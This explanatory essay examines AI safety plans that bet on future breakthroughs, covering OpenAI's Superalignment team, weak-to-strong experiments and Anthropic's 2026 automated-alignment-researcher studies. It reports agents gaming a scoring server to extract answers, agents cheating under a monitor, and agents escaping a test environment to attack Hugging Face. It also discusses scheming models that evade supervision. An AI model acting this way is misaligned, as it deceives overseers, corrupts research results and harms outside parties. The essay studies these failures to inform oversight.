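# Why AI safety plans that rely on a future breakthrough arriving in time are risky

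## What it means for a safety plan to depend on a later breakthrough

One leading plan for making very powerful AI safe is to have AI do most of the work. Developers first build AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) to run safety experiments, and confirm that these agents are not secretly working against them. Each generation of agents then helps gather the evidence that the next one is safe, and people hand over the research once the agents do every part of it better than they can. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the plan in roughly these steps to criticise it.

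As of December 2026, nobody can carry out this plan in full, because developers lack both agents that outperform people at all of the research and a dependable way to check what those agents produce. Other plans for advanced AI also rely on a scientific result, tool or law that does not exist yet. Whether such a plan is sensible depends on how likely the missing piece is to arrive in time and on what the developers will do if it does not.

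### The terms

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, similarly defined it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as the AI trying to do what you want it to do. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* explains that alignment concerns a system's motives, not its knowledge or morals. An aligned AI could be too stupid to succeed, or it could faithfully run a large email fraud for a scammer.

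Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes economic, scientific and military ability. Such a system would strain current alignment methods, which depend on people judging what a model does. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) says that humans will not be able to reliably supervise AI much smarter than they are.

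Supervision is harder still if the model is scheming, that is, strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A scheming model could behave well whenever it suspected a test, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence that it was safe. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, might offer a way round this by showing what the model represents and why it acts as it does. Developers train a model instead of writing it line by line, and the result is billions of numbers whose workings they mostly cannot read. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared looking for deceit from the outside to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him.

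The *awaited breakthrough* is a result, tool or law that a safety plan needs but that does not yet exist in usable form. The *deadline* is when the dangerous capability arrives, so the breakthrough must be in use by then. The deadline has no fixed date, and it moves closer whenever AI progress speeds up. In November 2026, Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that he saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down.

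A *fallback* is an action prepared in advance in case the awaited breakthrough is late or fails. OpenAI's 2023 announcement gave the company four years to solve superintelligence alignment but included no fallback. In a footnote, OpenAI hoped that its findings would "let us and the community plan appropriately" if confidence in the solutions fell short.

Current plans depend mainly on three breakthroughs that haven't happened yet. The first is automated alignment research, the opening example, in which AI systems do alignment research with little or no human help. The second is interpretability good enough to expose a dangerous model before anyone relies on it. Amodei described this effort as a race against the growing intelligence of the models. The third is regulation that binds every serious developer, including those who would rather not be careful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't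 solved* reports an estimate that suggests how much may depend on regulation. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that existential risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7%, given political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety.

### Ordinary reliance and reliance with no way out

Every long project relies on research that nobody has done yet, and often that is the right choice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of drug discovery. If AI will soon dramatically speed up the search for new drugs, extra money spent on searching by hand today adds little, because the later search will achieve far more. Waiting does some harm in the meantime, but it does not make the later search less effective.

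They also list the conditions under which waiting is a mistake. The problem may arrive before the help does. For example, a small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control any more capable AI that came later. The chance to influence a decision may pass early, as with the laws on autonomous weapons that governments are settling now. Some remedies, such as institutions and treaties, can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence would not necessarily speed up the negotiations. Decision-makers may also be slow to use the help when it comes.

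MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which problems society can leave to a superintelligence that is already aligned. Alignment is a worse problem to postpone, because until someone solves it, people won't know whether they can trust the superintelligence to help.

Relying on future research is risky when a plan has no acceptable outcome if the research fails. A drug company whose compound fails its trials loses money but carries on. A developer whose alignment research fails can also reach an acceptable outcome by not building the next system, but only if the plan included that option and someone has the authority to take it. Without that option, the plan is safe only if the research succeeds.

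*Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* made this objection to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who contributed to OpenAI's 2023 effort and later published a widely read essay series on superintelligence. The response supports continued alignment work, since nobody can rule out a string of breakthroughs, but opposes plans that depend on that work succeeding. It argues that Aschenbrenner's proposal gives up on cases where alignment fails in order to do better in cases where it succeeds. Aschenbrenner himself had expressed caution in his 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. He expected that using weaker AIs to align stronger ones would work in many circumstances and fail in others, and wrote that it "really shouldn't be our only plan".

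### Five questions to put to such a plan

1. Does the plan describe the breakthrough well enough for people to recognise it? OpenAI held that solving the problem included producing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. That is a standard of persuasion, and persuasive research can be wrong. Aschenbrenner guessed that the field would by default end up in an ambiguous position, in which developers must either gamble on releasing a superhuman system or block it without clear proof of danger.

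2. Will the breakthrough exist by the deadline? Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on the alignment problem, points out that a developer could have AI researchers as good as the top human experts and still run out of time, or give them too little computing power, money and staff. The timing is awkward for automated research in particular. Jan Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, expects that as AI takes over more of AI research, capabilities may improve much more rapidly and leave little time to work out how to align superintelligence. The progress that brings the automated researcher closer also brings the deadline closer.

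3. Will it work on the systems that matter? Leike, who co-led OpenAI's 2023 effort and has since joined Anthropic, describes present alignment work as being "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, likewise judged most current language models pretty well aligned and remained very worried about future ones. Nor can researchers test the final system directly, by placing it where it could do serious harm and watching. They have to study proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results carry over.

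4. Will those in charge use it? A method can exist and sit idle. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention procurement rules and privacy concerns that keep officials from using advanced AI, and leaders who follow only the advice they find appealing. Competition adds to this, because a company or country willing to take shortcuts on safety can get ahead of the ones that are not.

5. If the breakthrough is late, will anyone know in time, and what will they do? Bowkis and colleagues separate two failures that call for different defences. In one, the researchers find no solution and are aware of it, so they can still hold back. In the other, the research looks compelling but contains errors that nobody has caught, and the developers deploy a misaligned system in the belief that it is safe. Christiano told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start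 to go wrong and respond properly. Gradual change makes noticing harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing beforehand on a marker for the start of explosive AI progress, for instance the point at which AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers.

A single bad answer can make a plan fail. For example, an excellent tool that arrives on time doesn't help if the leading developer ignores it. Even if the chance of a good answer to each question is fairly high, the chance of good answers to all of them can be low.

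### The case for relying on later progress

Most people who favour these plans do so because they think the problem may be too large for the tools and people now available. Carlsmith observes that human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI speeds up AI development while safety work still depends on those few humans, they will probably run out of time unless developers hold back a great deal.

Carlsmith then compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. Humans could do all the work themselves, or they could first build an AI that can safely do alignment research at the level of top human experts, then continue with its help. Building that researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could complete the humans-only route could also complete the assisted one. But people might manage to build the researcher and still be unable to finish without its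 help. Where both routes are possible, he expects the assisted one to be faster. He adds that nobody expects humans to build superintelligence without AI helping to improve AI capabilities, so it is natural to want AI's help with alignment too.

Leike describes an even more modest target. He says developers need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They will be able to check its work, he argues, because it is in their own field. He also has evidence that effort improves alignment. On Anthropic's automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving, the Claude models released in September and November 2025 did markedly better than those released in May. Leike calls the audits a very imperfect metric. They also measure models that people can still understand, so they are better evidence about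 the first automated researcher than about anything it might go on to build.

Another argument is that a developer that stops alone may just pass the lead to a less careful rival. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, an essay hostile to these plans, gives the starkest version of this defence, which is that the plan may well kill everyone, but if this company does not build superintelligence, another will build it with worse methods. The risk of theft also makes stopping harder. Christiano told Patel that if a laboratory built a very powerful system and then delayed its use for safety's sake, there is a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would leak or be stolen. Amodei holds that nobody can stop the underlying technology, but that people can influence the order in which things get built.

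Partial success may also help. Amodei argues that interpretability is not all-or-nothing, because each advance helps developers find more of the faults in their models. That is a fair point about research, but it is less convincing when a plan has a deadline. A tool that detects most dangerous models lowers the risk, but a developer still has to decide what to do about a model the tool may have missed.

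### Why a late solution may be no use

Science usually recovers from its mistakes because later work exposes them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. The idea was widely accepted without supporting evidence until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced physicists to abandon it. The mistake set physics back some decades, but the field recovered. An overly optimistic assessment of a powerful AI is harder to recover from, because developers act on it by deploying the system. The harm may come before anyone finds the error, and if the system has taken control by then, a correct theory of alignment published the following year would be too late to undo it.

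*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* argues that AI companies face a problem of unknown difficulty, plan to solve it with a method nobody has used before, and risk catastrophe if they fail. It compares them to NASA planning a moon landing with wooden rockets before the invention of metalworking, and reporting good progress because it has moved from maple to oak. The comparison is a little unfair to Carlsmith, since better wood does not help invent metalworking, whereas better AI may well help with alignment research. It is fairer about the order of events, because the companies are building towards the dangerous stage before they have the alignment methods that are supposed to make it safe.

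How worrying this is depends partly on how hard alignment is, and experts disagree widely about that. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like our present understanding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of their co-authors, debated the question in August 2026 with Geoffrey Irving, a researcher on methods for supervising advanced AI. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky thought aligning superintelligence was more or less beyond the reach of current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, Carlsmith's comparison of routes offers little reassurance, because even a tireless copy of the best human researchers might not be enough. Carlsmith allows for that case, in which the remaining options are never to build superintelligence or to look for ways of enhancing human researchers, but he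 thinks it unwise to rely on such alternatives.

But Irving also co-wrote, with Bowkis, the paper that warns of compelling and catastrophically misleading safety assessments. Someone can think the problem is solvable and still think a developer might wrongly believe it has been solved. According to Patel's account of the November 2026 interview, Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AIs will find the answer while AI progress is at its fastest. Those odds are a strong reason both to do the research and to have an alternative ready.

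That second reason still applies despite the argument from rivals. One company stopping alone may achieve little, which is an argument for agreements among the rivals. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why these agreements cannot wait for the research results. While nobody knows who will lead, the United States and China could each prefer a guaranteed share of power and resources to a small chance of having everything. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has that incentive to share.

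## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023–2024

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment research team. The company admitted that it had no way to steer a superintelligence or stop one from going rogue, and it thought one could arrive within the decade. It gave the team four years to solve the core technical problem and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. Because OpenAI had specified the breakthrough it needed, a budget and a deadline, readers can check what became of each.

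OpenAI was optimistic because several ideas had done well in early experiments, researchers had increasingly useful measures of progress, and they could study many of the problems on existing models. The company considered alignment fundamentally a machine learning problem and tried to recruit machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment.

### The plan

The team's plan depended on automating alignment research. The team wanted to build an AI roughly as good at this research as a person, then scale it up with vast amounts of compute to align more capable systems step by step.

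The first automated researcher had to be trustworthy, so the team planned how to train and test it. Where the work was too difficult for people to judge, other AI systems would help, for instance by pointing out mistakes, an approach called scalable oversight. The team also wanted to understand how a model trained this way would behave on tasks that nobody had supervised. To check the model, the team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in the model's internals. Finally, the team would deliberately train some misaligned models and confirm that its methods detected the worst of them.

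Soon after the announcement, Leike explained the plan to Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He expected AI to take over one type of task after another until it did 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. The few human researchers could then produce perhaps a hundred or a thousand times as much. He expected the AI industry to automate ordinary engineering anyway, such as running experiments and looking at the results. His team's job was to automate decisions about what to investigate, in a field whose experts disagree about the most promising directions.

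Filan objected that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about misalignment, so it might already be dangerous. He also asked what would be left for the AI to solve if people could align it. Leike thought this depended on the order in which models acquire their skills. Developers could measure how good a model was at lying, or at copying itself out of the company's computers, and compare that with how much it helped with research. He also proposed giving the AI small, self-contained tasks so that it would not need long-term goals of its own.

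Filan replied that working out what an aligned AI needs is a large part of the difficulty, and that this work is hard to break into small tasks. Leike answered that people could judge whether a proposed direction looked better than their own ideas without waiting years for the outcome. That may well work for an experiment whose results arrive next week, but it is less reassuring for the big questions, where the plan would depend on people recognising good alignment research.

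Leike accepted that the same AI could also make AI more capable. He argued that if both fields benefited equally, alignment would still gain more because it had far fewer people to begin with. This holds if each field gets a similar amount of extra labour. But AI systems doing research need compute, so whoever divides up the compute decides how much of the new labour goes to alignment. The 20% pledge therefore mattered to the plan itself as well as to the team's budget.

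A footnote in the announcement addressed what to do if confidence stayed low, but it didn't specify any action, such as delaying a model, or who would have the authority to order one.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

In December 2023 the team published an experiment on its central problem of how people can supervise AI smarter than they are. Nobody had a superintelligence to test, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superintelligence.

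They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the large model separately on correct answers to get a ceiling for how well it could do. They hoped the large model already knew how to do the task from its earlier training, so that even flawed labels would bring this knowledge out.

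Their measure is called *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score)

The student is the large model trained on the small model's labels. If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling is 90%, and the student gets 75%, then the student has recovered half the gap and its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the supervisor's wrong labels.

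Burns and colleagues used models related to GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship. The largest had about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest. Results varied a lot by task. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was only as good as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Rewarding the student during training for confidence in its own answers, even where it disagreed with the supervisor, raised that figure to nearly 80%.

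The results on chess puzzles were worse. With the smallest supervisors, the student recovered almost none of the gap, and for a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of it. The researchers improved the chess results by working in stages, with each model labelling examples for a slightly larger one. OpenAI's plan for reaching superintelligence relied on much the same idea, but in early tests the staged method helped only a little on the language questions and not at all on the third task.

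That third task was to predict which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer. It was the closest to real alignment work, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots to behave well. It also had the worst results. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, although extra training on the conversations themselves added 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues concluded that the standard method of the time, in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the ones they like, would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further advances.

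The researchers called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend relying on them yet. They also gave two reasons why the experiment might be easier than the real problem. First, a superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it may learn to repeat its supervisors' mistakes, whereas a large model seems to find a small model's mistakes hard to copy. Second, the large models had already read a great deal of competent human writing on tasks like these. Superhuman knowledge may be harder to bring out because nobody has written it down.

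The researchers also needed the correct answers to calculate PGR, and people will not have those answers for questions that are too hard for them. They did not test a student that was trying to deceive its supervisor.

Later theory suggests that the supervisor's quality still matters a great deal. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on how far the student's errors can fall. The supervisor has to do well on new examples and be about as confident as its accuracy justifies. A student that trains for too long also starts to copy the supervisor's errors. So better training methods can help a weak supervisor, but people would still need to supervise reasonably well.

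### How the team ended

In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within days of each other. The company dissolved the team and gave its remaining members, about 25 people, other jobs. The project had lasted just over ten months of its planned four years.

A few days later Fortune published Kahn's (2024) investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told him it had never received anything close to the promised compute. The team's compute came out of OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reviewed every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for more. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. All the sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

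Leike confirmed part of this under his own name. In posts quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". So there is good evidence of a shortage, but the claim that the team got far less than 20% depends on the anonymous sources.

Most of Kahn's sources said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back, but one said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The sources thought Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over compute, and he did not return to work after Altman's reinstatement.

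According to one source, OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years with most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team, since the fourth year was still far off. Without an agreed schedule, a team can't easily complain that it is getting too little. The pledge also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would have become a smaller part of the total as the company bought more chips.

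Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike in a public statement, which Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reproduces in full. They thanked him and said there was "no proven playbook" for building AI as capable as people. They promised rigorous testing and more safety research, including on scalable oversight. They wrote that they did not yet know when their systems would be safe enough to release, and they accepted that this might cause delays. They did not mention the 20% pledge or the end of the team, although OpenAI told reporters it was spreading the team's work across the company.

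Kahn took the statement to mean that OpenAI would concentrate on testing the models it was developing and do less theoretical work on making far more powerful ones safe. That shift is reasonable in one respect, because testing actual systems finds faults in them. But OpenAI had set up Superalignment because it expected people to lose the ability to judge its systems, and more testing by people does not solve that problem.

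The team's closure is weak evidence either way about whether AI can do alignment research, because the team had not built its automated researcher and its main experiment gave mixed results. But the assumption that a company racing to release products would keep funding the work proved wrong. Anyone whose plan depends on a future breakthrough should therefore ask who controls the money and compute, and what happens if those people change their minds.

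### The goals for 2026 and 2028

OpenAI came back to the idea in a different form. According to The Information, its new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said on a livestream in autumn 2025 that he expected AI that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and AI capable of more advanced research by March 2028.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, that it had met the first goal. It used "intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026) explains in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the system due in 2028 would be able to set its own research questions. It would also need less supervision.

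So far, most of the progress has been in Leike's first group of tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish an estimated 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but high-level planning makes up only a tiny part of what they produce. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found that agents beat experienced researchers at reducing alignment faults that existing tests can measure.

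OpenAI's current plan still resembles its 2023 bet. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, puts building an automated AI researcher, and working with it on alignment, first among OpenAI's priorities. He doubts that anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of how models carry their training over to new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI. The Superalignment team wanted an alignment researcher, whereas the system planned for 2028 would also work on AI capabilities. How its time is divided therefore matters more, and neither OpenAI's September report nor Pachocki's essay includes a commitment to give alignment a fixed share of compute.

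The dates have also moved. The original four years end in July 2027, eight months before the automated researcher is due. In 2023, the plan was for the team to build that researcher first and then use it to solve alignment, all within the four years. OpenAI now gives a date for the researcher, but it gives no date for solving alignment in these September publications.

The company is also more open about the danger. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully automates the building of its successors, and that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace. Pachocki writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until there are shared safety standards, which he wants to become mandatory. Yet his strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is that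 people will need them to defend against other AI. Kahn calls this circular, and it is hard to see when a company that reasons this way would feel safe enough to stop.

OpenAI has since proposed a stricter rule for its own training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, calls for developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its results. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI says it is still working towards that standard. Measurement, one of its reasons for optimism in 2023, also remains a problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, describes tests, monitoring and adversarial audits,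 and explains where each falls short.

OpenAI now has at least the beginning of a fallback. It promises to slow or stop work on systems that it cannot make safe enough. In the summer of 2026, its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then suspended for two weeks reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while it tightened security. This is an improvement on the footnote of 2023, although OpenAI still decides for itself when a risk is unacceptable.

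A second restriction, in August, had less effect on the total amount of research. OpenAI had early evidence that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, so it required researchers to run Astra in more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concluded that debates about the pace of AI should also cover what companies do with the computing power freed by such restrictions.

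## Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers, 2026

Two years after OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, Leike and colleagues at Anthropic gave AI agents the weak-to-strong problem his old team had studied. Four months later, an overlapping group there had agents work on ten faults in the behaviour of small models. In both experiments the agents outscored human researchers, though under conditions that favoured the agents, and some of the agents cheated.

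### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose the weak-to-strong problem for *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* because a single number measures success, which is unusual in alignment research. That number is performance gap recovered (PGR), the 0-to-1 measure that OpenAI's team had used.

The weak teacher was an open model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the strong student had 4 billion, so each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, the kind of task on which OpenAI's team had its worst results. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23.

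The researchers then started nine agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace, a shared forum and code store, and access to a server that returned the PGR of any predictions the agent submitted. The correct answers stayed outside the workspaces. Each agent got a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data, and decided everything else for itself. After five days and about 800 agent-hours, the best PGR was 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

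Some of the methods were simple. One trained the student on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps, and reached a PGR of 0.68. A more elaborate method reached 0.93. It looked inside the student for a pattern that seemed to separate right answers from wrong ones, and gave more weight to the teacher's labels when they agreed with that pattern. Many directions succeeded even though Wen and colleagues had expected them to fail. They say that, for now, checking the agents' methods takes far less time than inventing them would have.

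Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents did worse when researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps. These agents rushed into full experiments instead of running small tests first. But agents with no assigned starting points soon converged on a few similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

The comparison favored the agents, which began with the researchers' own code for the earlier methods and worked for many more hours. They could also request unlimited scores from the server, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat higher than the same method would score on new questions.

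### How the agents gamed the score

Unlimited scoring also let the agents extract correct answers from the server. The agents picked the five test questions they were least certain about and, for each one, submitted their predictions twice, changing only the answer to that question. Whichever version scored higher contained the right answer. In an extreme case, an agent trained many models that differed only in their random starting conditions, kept the luckiest one, and used it to train the next generation.

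Wen and colleagues also prepared a mathematics task and a coding task, in which the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer every time. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also sorted the programs by which AI model had probably written them, and worked out which models' programs tended to be correct.

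The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they patched their set-up, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Some shortcuts also worked on the harder questions the researchers had set aside to test whether a method generalised, so that test did not expose them. Because of these problems, the researchers ran the main experiment on the chat task, which was harder to game.

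Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the mathematics and coding cheats, and that they do not invalidate the results. That seems fair for the cheats it found. The researchers had asked the agents to raise a number and left easier ways to raise it than doing good research, so the agents did not need a hidden objective to cheat. A developer relying on automated research would have to find all such shortcuts, including those nobody has thought of.

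### Moving the methods to other systems

To test whether the discoveries worked beyond one dataset, the researchers applied two of the methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding, where they could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter still about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained guesses, which are much poorer for code.

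Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the model's score by half a point, which is within the range of chance. The Decoder reported in its headline that Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task and that the results then vanished in production.

The headline is accurate about that trial, but the trial was small. Anthropic's announcement describes the method used in the trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. This method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and corrects the labels accordingly. They report no production test of the method that scored 0.97. They also suspect that their way of eliciting the larger model's own judgement was too crude, because it made the model choose between A and B without any reasoning.

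So the failure is weak evidence that such methods cannot work on large models. But the researchers observed that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given, whereas a safety plan needs methods that work on systems nobody has built yet.

### Ten failures with a score

The second experiment covered a wider range of problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026, used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to retrain open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour for which public benchmarks exist, and for each one they picked a model with plenty of room to improve. Work on each failure followed the same loop:

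1. Four agents search the literature and write a shared survey of earlier methods, with enough detail to reproduce them.
2. Five research agents work in parallel. Each reads the survey and the others' results, chooses a method, and describes it in a short paper. The paper is final before the agent sees any result, so the agent cannot adjust its explanation afterwards.
3. A monitoring agent reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data, or that copies good behaviour from the research agent or another stronger model. A further check compares the code with the paper.
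4. The approved code trains the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents to see. Each agent then starts again with only its notes, for up to 48 hours or until scores stop rising.

The agents knew the names of the three to five benchmarks that counted towards their score, but never saw the test questions. For each failure, the researchers also kept back one more benchmark, which they never mentioned to the agents.

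The score is the share of *headroom* closed, where headroom is the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect score:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

Suppose a model starts at 0.50 on three benchmarks, and training raises it to 0.95, 0.80 and 0.70. It has closed 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 of the headroom. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions (the cube root of their product), which is 0.6. If the third benchmark had stayed at 0.50, the overall score would have been 0, although the ordinary average would still have been 0.5. An agent therefore cannot do well by improving the model on some benchmarks and neglecting another.

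| Failure | What the model does | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States under pressure what it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
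| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without signalling what it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to the user's stated belief | 26% |

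These percentages show that the agents made progress on every failure they attempted. They come from different benchmarks and models, so comparing them does not establish that deception is easier to fix than sycophancy. The agents mostly refined published techniques. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

### How well the fixes held up

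For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the benchmark the researchers had withheld. The researchers then applied a leading method for each failure to a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger, and the improvement persisted. When they let agents optimise for only one benchmark, the resulting method did not generalise, so using a variety of benchmarks seems to matter.

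The researchers also ran automated audits with a tool called Petri, which generates new situations for each test. The retrained models did better on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. This is the best evidence in the experiment, because the researchers did not use Petri to choose which methods to report. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and judged these audits, and Claude Opus 4.8 did the research and the monitoring. If Claude models share a blind spot, it could affect every stage. Anthropic has released the code, so other groups can repeat the experiment with different models as researchers and judges.

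The hidden benchmarks were also fairly close to the visible ones, because Chen and colleagues required each to test the same mechanism in new circumstances. They regard lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms, for example, so a method that passed their deception test might do nothing to stop a model from lying when told to.

Instruction-following scores also fell for all ten chosen methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, according to an appendix to the researchers' report. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic's announcement, said that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities. The researchers had rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but the check used so few test questions that it could reliably catch only drops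 of more than about 11 to 13 points. According to the appendix, the check ruled out a collapse in capability but did not certify that capability was unchanged.

### The 28 human researchers

For comparison, 28 researchers who had each published on at least one of the failures spent up to eight hours devising a method. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

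But the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results and could not revise them, while the agents revised theirs constantly. The agents' reported score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. On deception, Anthropic compares 85% for the agents with 20% for the humans, but the first figure averages the winning methods from several runs and the second averages all six human ideas. The researchers say they do not treat this as a direct comparison. They also acknowledge that stronger researchers at leading companies, with more time and resources, might have done better.

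In a better-matched test, agents started from one of the human ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so a fresh suggestion from an expert did not measurably improve the results. The agents still depended on human ideas, because both groups had read the same survey of human research. Agents can now make some of the decisions about what to investigate that Leike had hoped to automate in 2023, at least once people have defined the problem and how to score the results.

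### Cheating under a monitor

The research agents in August submitted trained models instead of predictions, so they could not extract answers as their predecessors had. Some still tried to cheat. After the runs, Claude Opus 4.8 searched the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and identified 39 such cases, or 2.4%.

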